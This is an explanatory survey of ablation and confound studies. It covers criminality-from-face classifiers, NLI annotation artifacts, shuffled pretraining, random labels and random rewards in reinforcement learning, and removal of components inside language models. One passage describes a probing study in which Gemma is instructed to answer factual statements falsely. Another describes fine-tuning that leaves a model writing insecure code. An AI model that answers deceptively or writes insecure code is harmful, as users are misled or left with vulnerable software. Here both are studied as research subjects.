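In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang reported that a CNN could separate criminals from non-criminals with 89.5% accuracy. Calling everyone a non-criminal would have scored 61%. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They removed the backgrounds, aligned the faces, converted the pictures to greyscale and gave them all the same overall distribution of brightness.

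So they controlled a good deal, but by selecting and editing pictures that other people had taken. The pictures of the two groups also came from different places:

| | From police sources | From the web |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 730 | 0 |
| Non-criminals | 0 | 1,126 |

Police had published 330 of the criminals' pictures as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that any difference between the police pictures of criminals and the web pictures of non-criminals therefore matches the label perfectly, which is a φ of 1 in the terms used for the planted correlations in medical images.

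They make the same objection to a study by Hashemi and Hall that reported 97% accuracy. Every "criminal" picture in that study was a scan of a printed police mugshot, and every other picture was a photograph of a live person from one of five other collections. One of the study's authors told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract it.

To show how easily this can happen, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 pictures from the same mugshot collection and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of faces. A simple classifier that used only the directions of edges in small patches told the two collections apart with 95.9% accuracy. It then labelled 63% of 689 pictures from a third collection as criminal, though probably almost none of the people in that collection had ever been convicted of anything.

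The demonstration shows that a model can reach this kind of accuracy from differences between photo sources, without any information about crime. It is less decisive for Wu and Zhang's study, because their two sets of identity photographs presumably looked more alike than mugshots and everyday pictures do. Bowyer and colleagues also mention a similar problem in studies of human judgment. In one study, participants could distinguish mugshots from photographs of students on a campus. In a later study that took both groups' pictures from the same source, participants did only slightly better than chance.

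Wu and Zhang had answered earlier critics in 2017 with *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They explained that the criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity portraits, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. This largely concedes the point about sources, since a company, unlike a government office, has reasons to make its staff look relaxed and prosperous. Wu and Zhang also admitted that they couldn't control for social status, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they did.

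Their technical defences don't remove the problem. When they gave the photographs random labels, the classifiers did no better than chance. They took this as proof that the original result wasn't *overfitting*, or memorising quirks of the training examples. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so a classifier that recognised the source would also do no better than chance.

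The researchers added random noise to the pictures to mask any traces of particular cameras, then trained again. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9% at the highest noise level. Some of the lost information may have come from the cameras and some from the faces. The remaining information could include anything coarser than the noise, such as lighting, distance from the camera or a slight smile.

Wu and Zhang also argued that models using only the positions of facial points, which reached 79–84% without noise, couldn't depend on the camera. But those positions change with expression and with the camera's distance and angle. Two of the three measurements that separated the groups were the curve of the upper lip and the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. The angle was about 20% smaller on average for criminals, and faint smiles among the non-criminals would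 produce a difference in that direction. Wu and Zhang say they controlled for obvious expressions but not subtle ones, and that their Chinese students and colleagues found the typical non-criminal faces more relaxed.

Masking parts of the photographs can't repair a data set like this, because the parts left visible still come from a different source for each group. If a new model could separate the groups by their eyes alone, criminals' eyes might differ from other men's, or the two sets of photographers might have lit them differently. Masking could expose a shortcut, for instance if a model could predict the label from a strip of background, but it couldn't show that no shortcuts remained.

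The researchers would need pictures for the empty cells of the table. Since the criminals' pictures were ordinary identity portraits, the obvious comparison is with portraits of unconvicted men from the same government offices. Bowyer and colleagues, who think the project cannot succeed, suggest two other designs for anyone who disagrees. One compares identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. The other compares two similar-looking people, one with a record and one without, cropped from the same group photograph so that the camera and lighting are the same.

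Neither design would make convictions an accurate label for criminality, and Wu and Zhang call it "a serious oversight" to have treated them as one. If police and judges treat men with certain faces more harshly, even perfectly matched photographs could show a real link between faces and convictions among men who were equally likely to commit crimes.

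## Changing the text that language models learn from or are prompted with

Text is easier to alter precisely than a photo of a face or an X-ray. Researchers can delete a sentence, shuffle the words or replace a label, and they know which words they changed. It is harder to know which cues they removed, or whether another model would respond the same way. Both problems recur in four disputes about what language models learn from text.

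### Judging two sentences from one

In *natural language inference*, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the question open. If the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the hypothesis is that she is not taking money for any of them, the right label is "contradiction". Doing the task as intended requires both sentences.

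Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got about 67% right on SNLI, the best-known data set for this task, and about 53% on the more varied MultiNLI, where guessing gets about a third. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of retrained ablation on ten data sets. Their model did better on six of them than one that always gave the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

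The cues came from how people wrote the data. Online workers were given a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. A quick way to write a contradiction is to add "not" or "nobody". Workers often dropped a detail, such as someone's gender, to write a hypothesis that the premise implied, and often added a purpose to write one that the premise neither implied nor contradicted.

As with the small text-only model that topped a chest X-ray benchmark, this shows only that the cues are available.

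Niven and Kao (2019) removed such cues by balancing them. Each item in the test they used has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. BERT, then a new Google language model, chose the right assumption up to 77% of the time, three points below untrained people. But the word "not" was more common in the right assumptions, and BERT reached 71% when it was trained on the assumptions alone. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone couldn't help. After training on the balanced data, BERT's best score was 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

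This is strong evidence that BERT had learned little from the original data except the cues. But the original training set had only about 1,200 items, and BERT might have learned the task from more data. The result is also weak evidence about today's much larger models.

Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), researchers had three models rewrite part of SNLI. BERT classifiers that read only the hypotheses labeled between 86% and 96% of the examples correctly, more than on the human version. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing seems to have similar patterns.

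*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tests a training method that gives less weight to examples whose hypothesis contains strong cues to the label. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. That is weak evidence that the method reduces reliance on the cues, because SNLI's test examples contain the same cues as its training examples. A test like Niven and Kao's, in which the cues no longer match the labels, would be more informative.

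### Shuffled sentences

Most language models first learn to predict missing words in a huge body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Sinha and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within every sentence of this text and pretrained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the result. They then trained it further (*fine-tuning*) on ordinary sentences from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from about 86% to about 83%, but it fell much more on a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mainly because models learn which words occur together, and that word order contributes little.

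However, models without *position embeddings*, the sets of learned numbers that mark each place in the text, did far worse. This is odd if the shuffled text contained nothing for the embeddings to learn. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined what the embeddings had learned and found information about the original word order.

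Some of it could survive because of when the shuffling took place:

1. Language models read *tokens*, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Software might split "unhappily" into "un", "happi" and "ly".
2. If researchers shuffle whole words and the software splits them afterwards, the three pieces stay together and in order.
3. To predict a hidden "happi", it helps to know that "un" comes just before it and "ly" just after. The model therefore learns which positions are next to each other and which comes first.
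4. When the model later trains on ordinary sentences, it can apply this knowledge to whole words.

Shuffling the pieces themselves breaks this chain, but Ravishankar and colleagues found that some information about order remained, because sentence length is related to how often each token occurs. Suppose half of all sentences have 5 tokens and half have 50, and each contains one full stop. After shuffling, the full stop is equally likely to be anywhere in its sentence. The third token is then a full stop in 11% of sentences (the average of 20% and 2%). Only the long sentences have a thirtieth token, and it is a full stop in 2% of them. A model can predict slightly better by distinguishing early positions from late ones, so it learns roughly where each position lies.

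Sinha and colleagues had therefore removed less than they intended. The choice of tests also mattered. Ravishankar and colleagues found that many tasks outside GLUE require word order information, often to an extent that models can't learn through fine-tuning.

Word order can also sometimes be recovered from the words alone. Most readers can put "bone the ate dog the" back in order, but they couldn't do the same for a shuffled "man bites dog", because "dog bites man" also makes sense. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), shuffling the input lowered performance on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the drop was small or absent when a language model first guessed the original order. So a model can rely on word order even when the order adds little information to the words themselves.

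Two years after the reply, researchers still had not settled why the shuffled models succeeded. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) uses word analogies to compare models pretrained on natural and shuffled text. The shuffled models did slightly better or slightly worse than those trained on natural text, depending on the kind of shuffling, while the model without position information did much worse. The paper lists three possible reasons (the tasks don't need word order, the models don't rely on it, or the shuffling leaves the essential part of it intact) and notes that researchers have not widely validated any of them.

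All this concerns models that fill in hidden words. Current chatbots instead write by predicting the next token, so one pretrained only on shuffled sentences would learn to write shuffled sentences.

### Wrong labels in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", without further training. This is called *in-context learning*. The model seems to learn from the examples which kind of review gets which label.

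In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) ran an ablation on fixed models, replacing the labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. Replacing the labels with random English words still worked better than removing them.

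A small drop can still be a large share of what the examples contribute. Yoo and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring that share:

Effect of correct labels = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 75% when the examples in its prompt have correct labels and 72% when they have random ones. If the model gets 45% without examples, correct labels account for 3 of the 30 points gained, or 10%. If it gets 70% without examples, they account for 3 of 5 points, or 60%. Yoo and colleagues found that how much correct labels mattered varied greatly between tasks and experimental settings.

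Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them, marking every positive review in the prompt "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. Large ones followed the reversed examples, and the accuracy of one OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, fell from 90% to 22.5%. That is far below chance, so the model must have used the labels.

These results are compatible. A model can't infer a consistent rule from random labels, so it may fall back on what it had already learned about reviews. Reversed labels do follow a consistent rule, but one that conflicts with that earlier learning. Min and colleagues' experiment shows that models can often perform familiar tasks without correct labels, but it doesn't show that they ignore labels that form a pattern.

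### Rewarding answers at random

The most active of the four disputes concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a later stage of training that has greatly improved language models at mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular algorithm called GRPO then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more probable and those with rewards below it less probable.

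Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed the information from the rewards used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested the model on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| Which answers get a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
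| Answers matching a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the requested format, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Among other models, OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Random or wrong rewards mostly left Meta's Llama models no better or made them worse.

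Shao and colleagues suggested that the training strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model couldn't run any and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%.

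To test whether the code was responsible, the researchers made the untrained Qwen model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Using Python more often could therefore plausibly explain most, but not all, of Qwen's gain from random rewards. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model improved on MATH-500 as much as before.

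Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this Qwen model scores much lower when the question is placed in the model's official chat template. Training with random rewards raised its score to roughly what it had already achieved without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one that reported this gain, with official or standardised scores for the same models. They argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without it.

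### Had Qwen seen the questions?

Wu and colleagues offered another explanation, that Qwen's pretraining data had included the test problems and their answers. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
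| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it had only the first 60% of each problem's text, which is hard to explain unless it had seen many of them before. The effect disappeared on the two newest benchmarks. Shao and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, every reward other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each of these contests has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

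Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, so that Qwen could not recall the answers, and trained it on problems of 5 or 10 steps. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that memorised answers, rather than Qwen's general strength in mathematics, explain the gains on MATH-500.

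The partial-question test is convincing evidence that Qwen was trained on much of MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that exposure. The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in being long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and the researchers replaced the usual reward for correct answers with one that gives partial credit for close answers. Qwen also started with much lower confidence in its answers, which might make random rewards fail even on problems that the model hadn't memorised.

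Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in the model's probabilities. As they trained Qwen with wrong rewards, it gave higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. This fits the idea that training brings out stored answers while making the model somewhat worse at handling language in general. They also traced the recall to particular layers of the network, but in that analysis they counted a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any question the model got right because it used more Python or a better format.

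On LiveMathBench, which Qwen had not memorised, they found a small improvement, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to skills the model already had, so even by their account, recall is not the only source of gains.

### Clipping

None of this explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit or a memory. On average, they should push an answer's probability down as often as up. Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on *clipping*, which limits how much GRPO changes a token's probability in one round of training. The usual limits are 20% above and 20% below the old value.

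A token with a probability of 85% has a lower limit of 68% and an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. A token at 50% can reach both of its limits, 40% and 60%. In Wu and colleagues' version of the argument, random pushes cancel out between the limits, but beyond a limit the average push is back towards the old value. A token that starts at 85% can therefore be pushed back up after falling below its lower limit, but it can never rise far enough to be pushed back down. Over many rounds, tokens that were already very probable become more so.

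When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the gains became unreliable, although some runs still improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same Qwen model, whose score often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also note that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculate that the ordinary pushes are at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

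That calculation is inconclusive, because the ordinary pushes go in random directions and largely cancel, while a small push that always goes the same way can add up. The conflicting experiments are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation. But both groups saw large differences between runs, so a handful of runs could easily mislead either group. Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026, and added that large gains on Qwen may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

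### Do strong models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues also dispute that memorisation explains the gains. They used random rewards and no clipping to train a version of Llama that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the training broke down.

This shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Their better evidence is a smaller Qwen model that may also have been trained on the problems but didn't improve in the same way. Exposure to the test therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, though it could still contribute to one.

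Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose 12 of a model's 16 answers are right. With correct rewards, the average is 0.75, so each right answer scores 0.25 above it, and the total push toward right answers is 12 × 0.25 = 3. If only 8 are right, the average is 0.5 and the total push is 8 × 0.5 = 4. With random rewards, the push averages zero in both cases, so by this measure the stronger model loses 3 and the weaker one loses 4.

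This could help explain why training was steadier for strong models. It doesn't explain why they improved, since both models lose the entire useful signal. Stronger models also don't always lose less under the formula, because a model with only 4 right answers out of 16 would lose 3 as well. Chen and colleagues add that rewarding wrong answers accounts for less of the damage in strong models, but a smaller harm doesn't explain the improvement either.

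### Wrong answers that were right

The experiment with wrong rewards had a simpler flaw. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

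Zhu and Kang removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the right format. This supports Shao and colleagues' suggestion that wrong answers can work like a format reward, since the model must at least present an answer that the program can read.

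Zhu and Kang also replaced the correct answers with random whole numbers, and the model ended up well below its starting score. This procedure differs from giving random rewards, so it does not refute the result obtained that way. A coin toss rewards half of all answers regardless of content, while a random answer key rewards only the rare answer that matches an arbitrary number, which steers the model towards particular wrong results.

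The choice of training questions may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics when all the training questions are mathematical and the model already tends to answer them correctly, but degrade its abilities when the questions cover many subjects. However, the narrow sets had 100 questions and the broad ones 10,000, so the number of questions could explain part of the difference.

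### Random rewards on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and used OLMo-2, the model family that had gained little from random rewards in the original study. They could apply the same reinforcement learning to OLMo-2 at many stages of its training because its developers have released copies saved along the way.

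After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the average score from 2.5% to 82%, while random ones added only 4.3 points. The developers then began *mid-training*, a stage with more carefully selected and task-focused text. After just 5 billion tokens of this, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% to an average of 40%. Results varied widely between runs, and four of the eight ended between 59% and 77.5%.

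Mao and colleagues tested whether the later copy improved more because it wrote better answers, so that more good answers received rewards by luck. They trained the earlier copy (the last from pretraining) and the later one (the first from mid-training) on identical answers with identical random rewards. On answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. On answers written by the earlier copy, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6, respectively. So the difference came at least partly from the model being trained.

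They also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the score of a later copy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they randomised the whole prompt, no run exceeded 23%. Since the prompts contained no problem to solve, the successful runs can't have strengthened correct solutions or recalled answers to the training questions. They may have strengthened something more general, such as working step by step and stating the result in the expected form. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement could be superficial in this way.

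These experiments show that random rewards can also raise scores through something other than recall. They don't rule out recall as a cause of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, where the evidence for it is good.

Shao and colleagues advised researchers to test new training methods on several model families, because Qwen improved with almost any reward. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that findings can conflict even within one family. Across twelve copies of OLMo-2 from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. It exceeded 10 points in only three copies. A researcher who tested only one copy could have concluded that random rewards help, do nothing or do harm.

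## Removing components inside a trained model

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and disable part of the trained model. This is still a fixed-model ablation, like the ones on images and prompts.

Most of this work uses transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to the list. The numbers that a part of the network produces for a particular input are its *activations*. Researchers remove parts of several sizes:

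- An *attention head* moves information from some tokens to others.
- A *neuron* is a single unit in an *MLP block*, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.
- A *direction* is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, which researchers remove by subtracting however much of it is present.
- A *feature* is a direction that comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the list by adding up a few patterns out of many thousands. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as computer code.

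### What to put in the gap

The rest of the network still expects a number from the missing part, so researchers have to supply one. They have four common choices:

- *Zero ablation* supplies 0.
- *Mean ablation* supplies the part's average activation over a set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* supplies its activation on another input, chosen at random.
- *Optimal ablation* supplies whichever constant keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to the originals.

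A made-up example shows why these can disagree. A neuron outputs 5, 6 and 10 on three equally common inputs, and the model's score equals the neuron's output.

| Ablation | Value supplied | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7.0 |
| Mean | 7 | 2.0 |
| Resample | 5, 6 or 10 | 2.2 |
| Optimal | 6 | 1.7 |

Suppose another neuron outputs 7 on every input. It carries no information, so the last three methods would leave the score unchanged. But zero ablation would change the score by 7, the same amount as for the first neuron.

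Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. *Spoofing* happens when the substitute value carries false information or is inconsistent with the network's other activations. None of the four substitutes depends on the current input, so they all delete the same information, and any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

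Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right next word is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, the substituted values caused most of the damage from the three older methods. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because every available value may give the network some information.

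### Probes and what they miss

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. As with race in the X-ray models, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the property. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model did so by removing the information a probe had found and measuring the model's behaviour, a method called *amnesic probing*. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much the task depended on it.

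Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe, a direction in the layer 20 activations, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

A sparse autoencoder broke those activations into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how much a tiny change in each would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 features in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

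They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. In the main test, features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers when the researchers removed 16 of them and 27% when they removed 54. Features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. On statements that had played no part in the ranking, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The researchers also compared several sets of equal size, averaging over five runs:

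| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features the output was most sensitive to | 5.4% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The last row shows that the model's answers depended on the direction the probe found, so in this case the property was both encoded and used. The study's title fits only the individual features, since many of those that lined up best with the probe had little effect on the answers.

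One reason is that a feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. When the researchers took activation into account, they found a set of features that flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction did, and they used no information about the model's output to find it. The features that the output was most sensitive to did no better than the ones closest to the probe, so measuring sensitivity can't replace the ablation either.

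Tiwari and colleagues also stress that the flips went one way. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so far more answers could flip in that direction. As a share of the original answers, 12% of the "True" ones and 4% of the "False" ones flipped, a much smaller asymmetry than 86 to 4. All of these results come from one layer of one model on one task.

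### Backups

As in the two-cue example, a model can stay accurate after losing something it relies on. When part of a network is removed, the remaining parts may also change their outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer of a language model made another compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in later layers, though the compensation was incomplete.

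The best-studied case is the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's margin, its score for the right name minus its score for the other one. Removing the three heads reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the heads hardly mattered.

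Eight other heads had compensated, roughly tripling their direct contribution to the right name, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held these eight at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing the three and the eight separately.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the three main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. The method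 takes much less computation than testing every combination of heads, but it requires knowing the main heads first.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a backup is a *counterweight* that always responds to the main part's signal, contributing less when the signal is strong and more when it is weak. On this view, removing the main part increases the backup's contribution but does not switch it on.

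To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of removing it. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise the same. If *a* is a neuron's normal activation on a statement, *m* is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and *v* is the value the researchers substitute, then:

Dose = (v − m) ÷ (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron's output to 0 gives a dose of (0 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = −2 on the true statement and (0 − 4) ÷ (2 − 4) = 2 on the false one. Zero ablation therefore makes both statements look twice as false as a false statement normally does, rather than removing the neuron's signal.

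In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues changed the one or two neurons that carried about half of the true-or-false answer by varying amounts, and measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed each time. The contributions of 68 parts roughly followed straight lines, whereas the contribution of a part that switched on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise. Of these 68 lines, 52 sloped the way a counterweight's should. Lines fitted to the results for three amounts also predicted the results for two intermediate amounts fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

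With so few doses, a gentle curve would also fit, as the researchers acknowledge, but a sudden switch looks unlikely for most of these parts. Gong and colleagues call their backups dormant, but their results fit the gradual account quite well. The eight heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. On either account, the effect of removing one part can badly understate its role.

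### Small effects on familiar data

The choice of test data also matters. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking either that a string had as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The string "(())" passes both checks and "(()(" fails both. To see which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on unfamiliar strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't nested.

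Some models had heads whose attention tracked the places where the nesting broke down, and these models usually followed the nesting rule. The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier brackets. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but on unfamiliar strings the effects were often large. Models with one kind of tracking head followed the nesting rule less than before, while models with another kind followed it more. The second kind of head had therefore been making models less likely to follow the rule, even though its presence seemed to indicate that they relied on it. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

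Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the model may just be counting brackets, which is enough to classify every familiar string. Attention spread evenly over all the brackets is well suited to counting because it averages over them, so a model could lose its ability to check nesting and still score almost perfectly on those strings. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but both support the researchers' warning that when an ablation barely reduces accuracy, this is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

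In a second task, turning English statements into questions, a type of head again predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar sentences. Removing those heads changed accuracy by less than one point on average, even on the unfamiliar sentences. Testing on new data therefore doesn't always reveal a hidden role, and some heads may be by-products of a rule and play no part in carrying it out.

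### Switching features off before and after training

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reports a contrast between ablating a finished model and ablating one during training. Enkhbayar tested whether a model learns to avoid insecure code from examples labelled "DO NOT USE". It apparently doesn't. After fine-tuning on such examples, Llama-3.2-3B wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its answers, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning.

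Enkhbayar then used a sparse autoencoder for another model, Gemma-2-2B, to find four features that were more active when the model wrote insecure code. Setting them to zero in the finished model had no useful effect, with 88% of answers still insecure. Fine-tuning with the same four features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. Enkhbayar concludes that redundant circuits compensate in the finished model, and that the behavior is too deeply embedded in the weights to remove without training.

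The 88% shows that the finished model could write insecure code without those four features. Backups could explain that, but so could a poor choice of features. A feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it, as the probe study showed.

The 0% is even harder to attribute to the features, because the paper reports no model that went through the same fine-tuning with the features left on, or with four random features turned off. More training alone could have changed the behavior. In a separate condition, fine-tuning on only secure code produced a rate of 10%. If the fine-tuning with the features off still included insecure examples, one would normally expect the network to learn from them in some other way, as networks retrained without a cue often do, so a fall to zero would need explaining.

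In the paper, telling the model that its training might be compromised also reduced the rate to 0%, without changing its weights. This is further evidence that the habit can be removed without training.

The study is also small. It gives no sample sizes, but the rates for the six training conditions are all multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with 30 answers per condition. If so, 76.7% and 83.3% are 23 and 25 answers, and the test could easily miss a real benefit from the warnings. The study also covers only models of at most 3 billion parameters and one kind of task. The contrast is a reason to run the missing controls on larger models, but it isn't yet good evidence that ablation during training works where ablation afterwards fails.

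### Does a part belong to one task?

When an ablation shows that a set of parts is necessary for a task, researchers often call the set the *circuit* for that task, which implies that what it does is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this implication on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the task with Mary and John.

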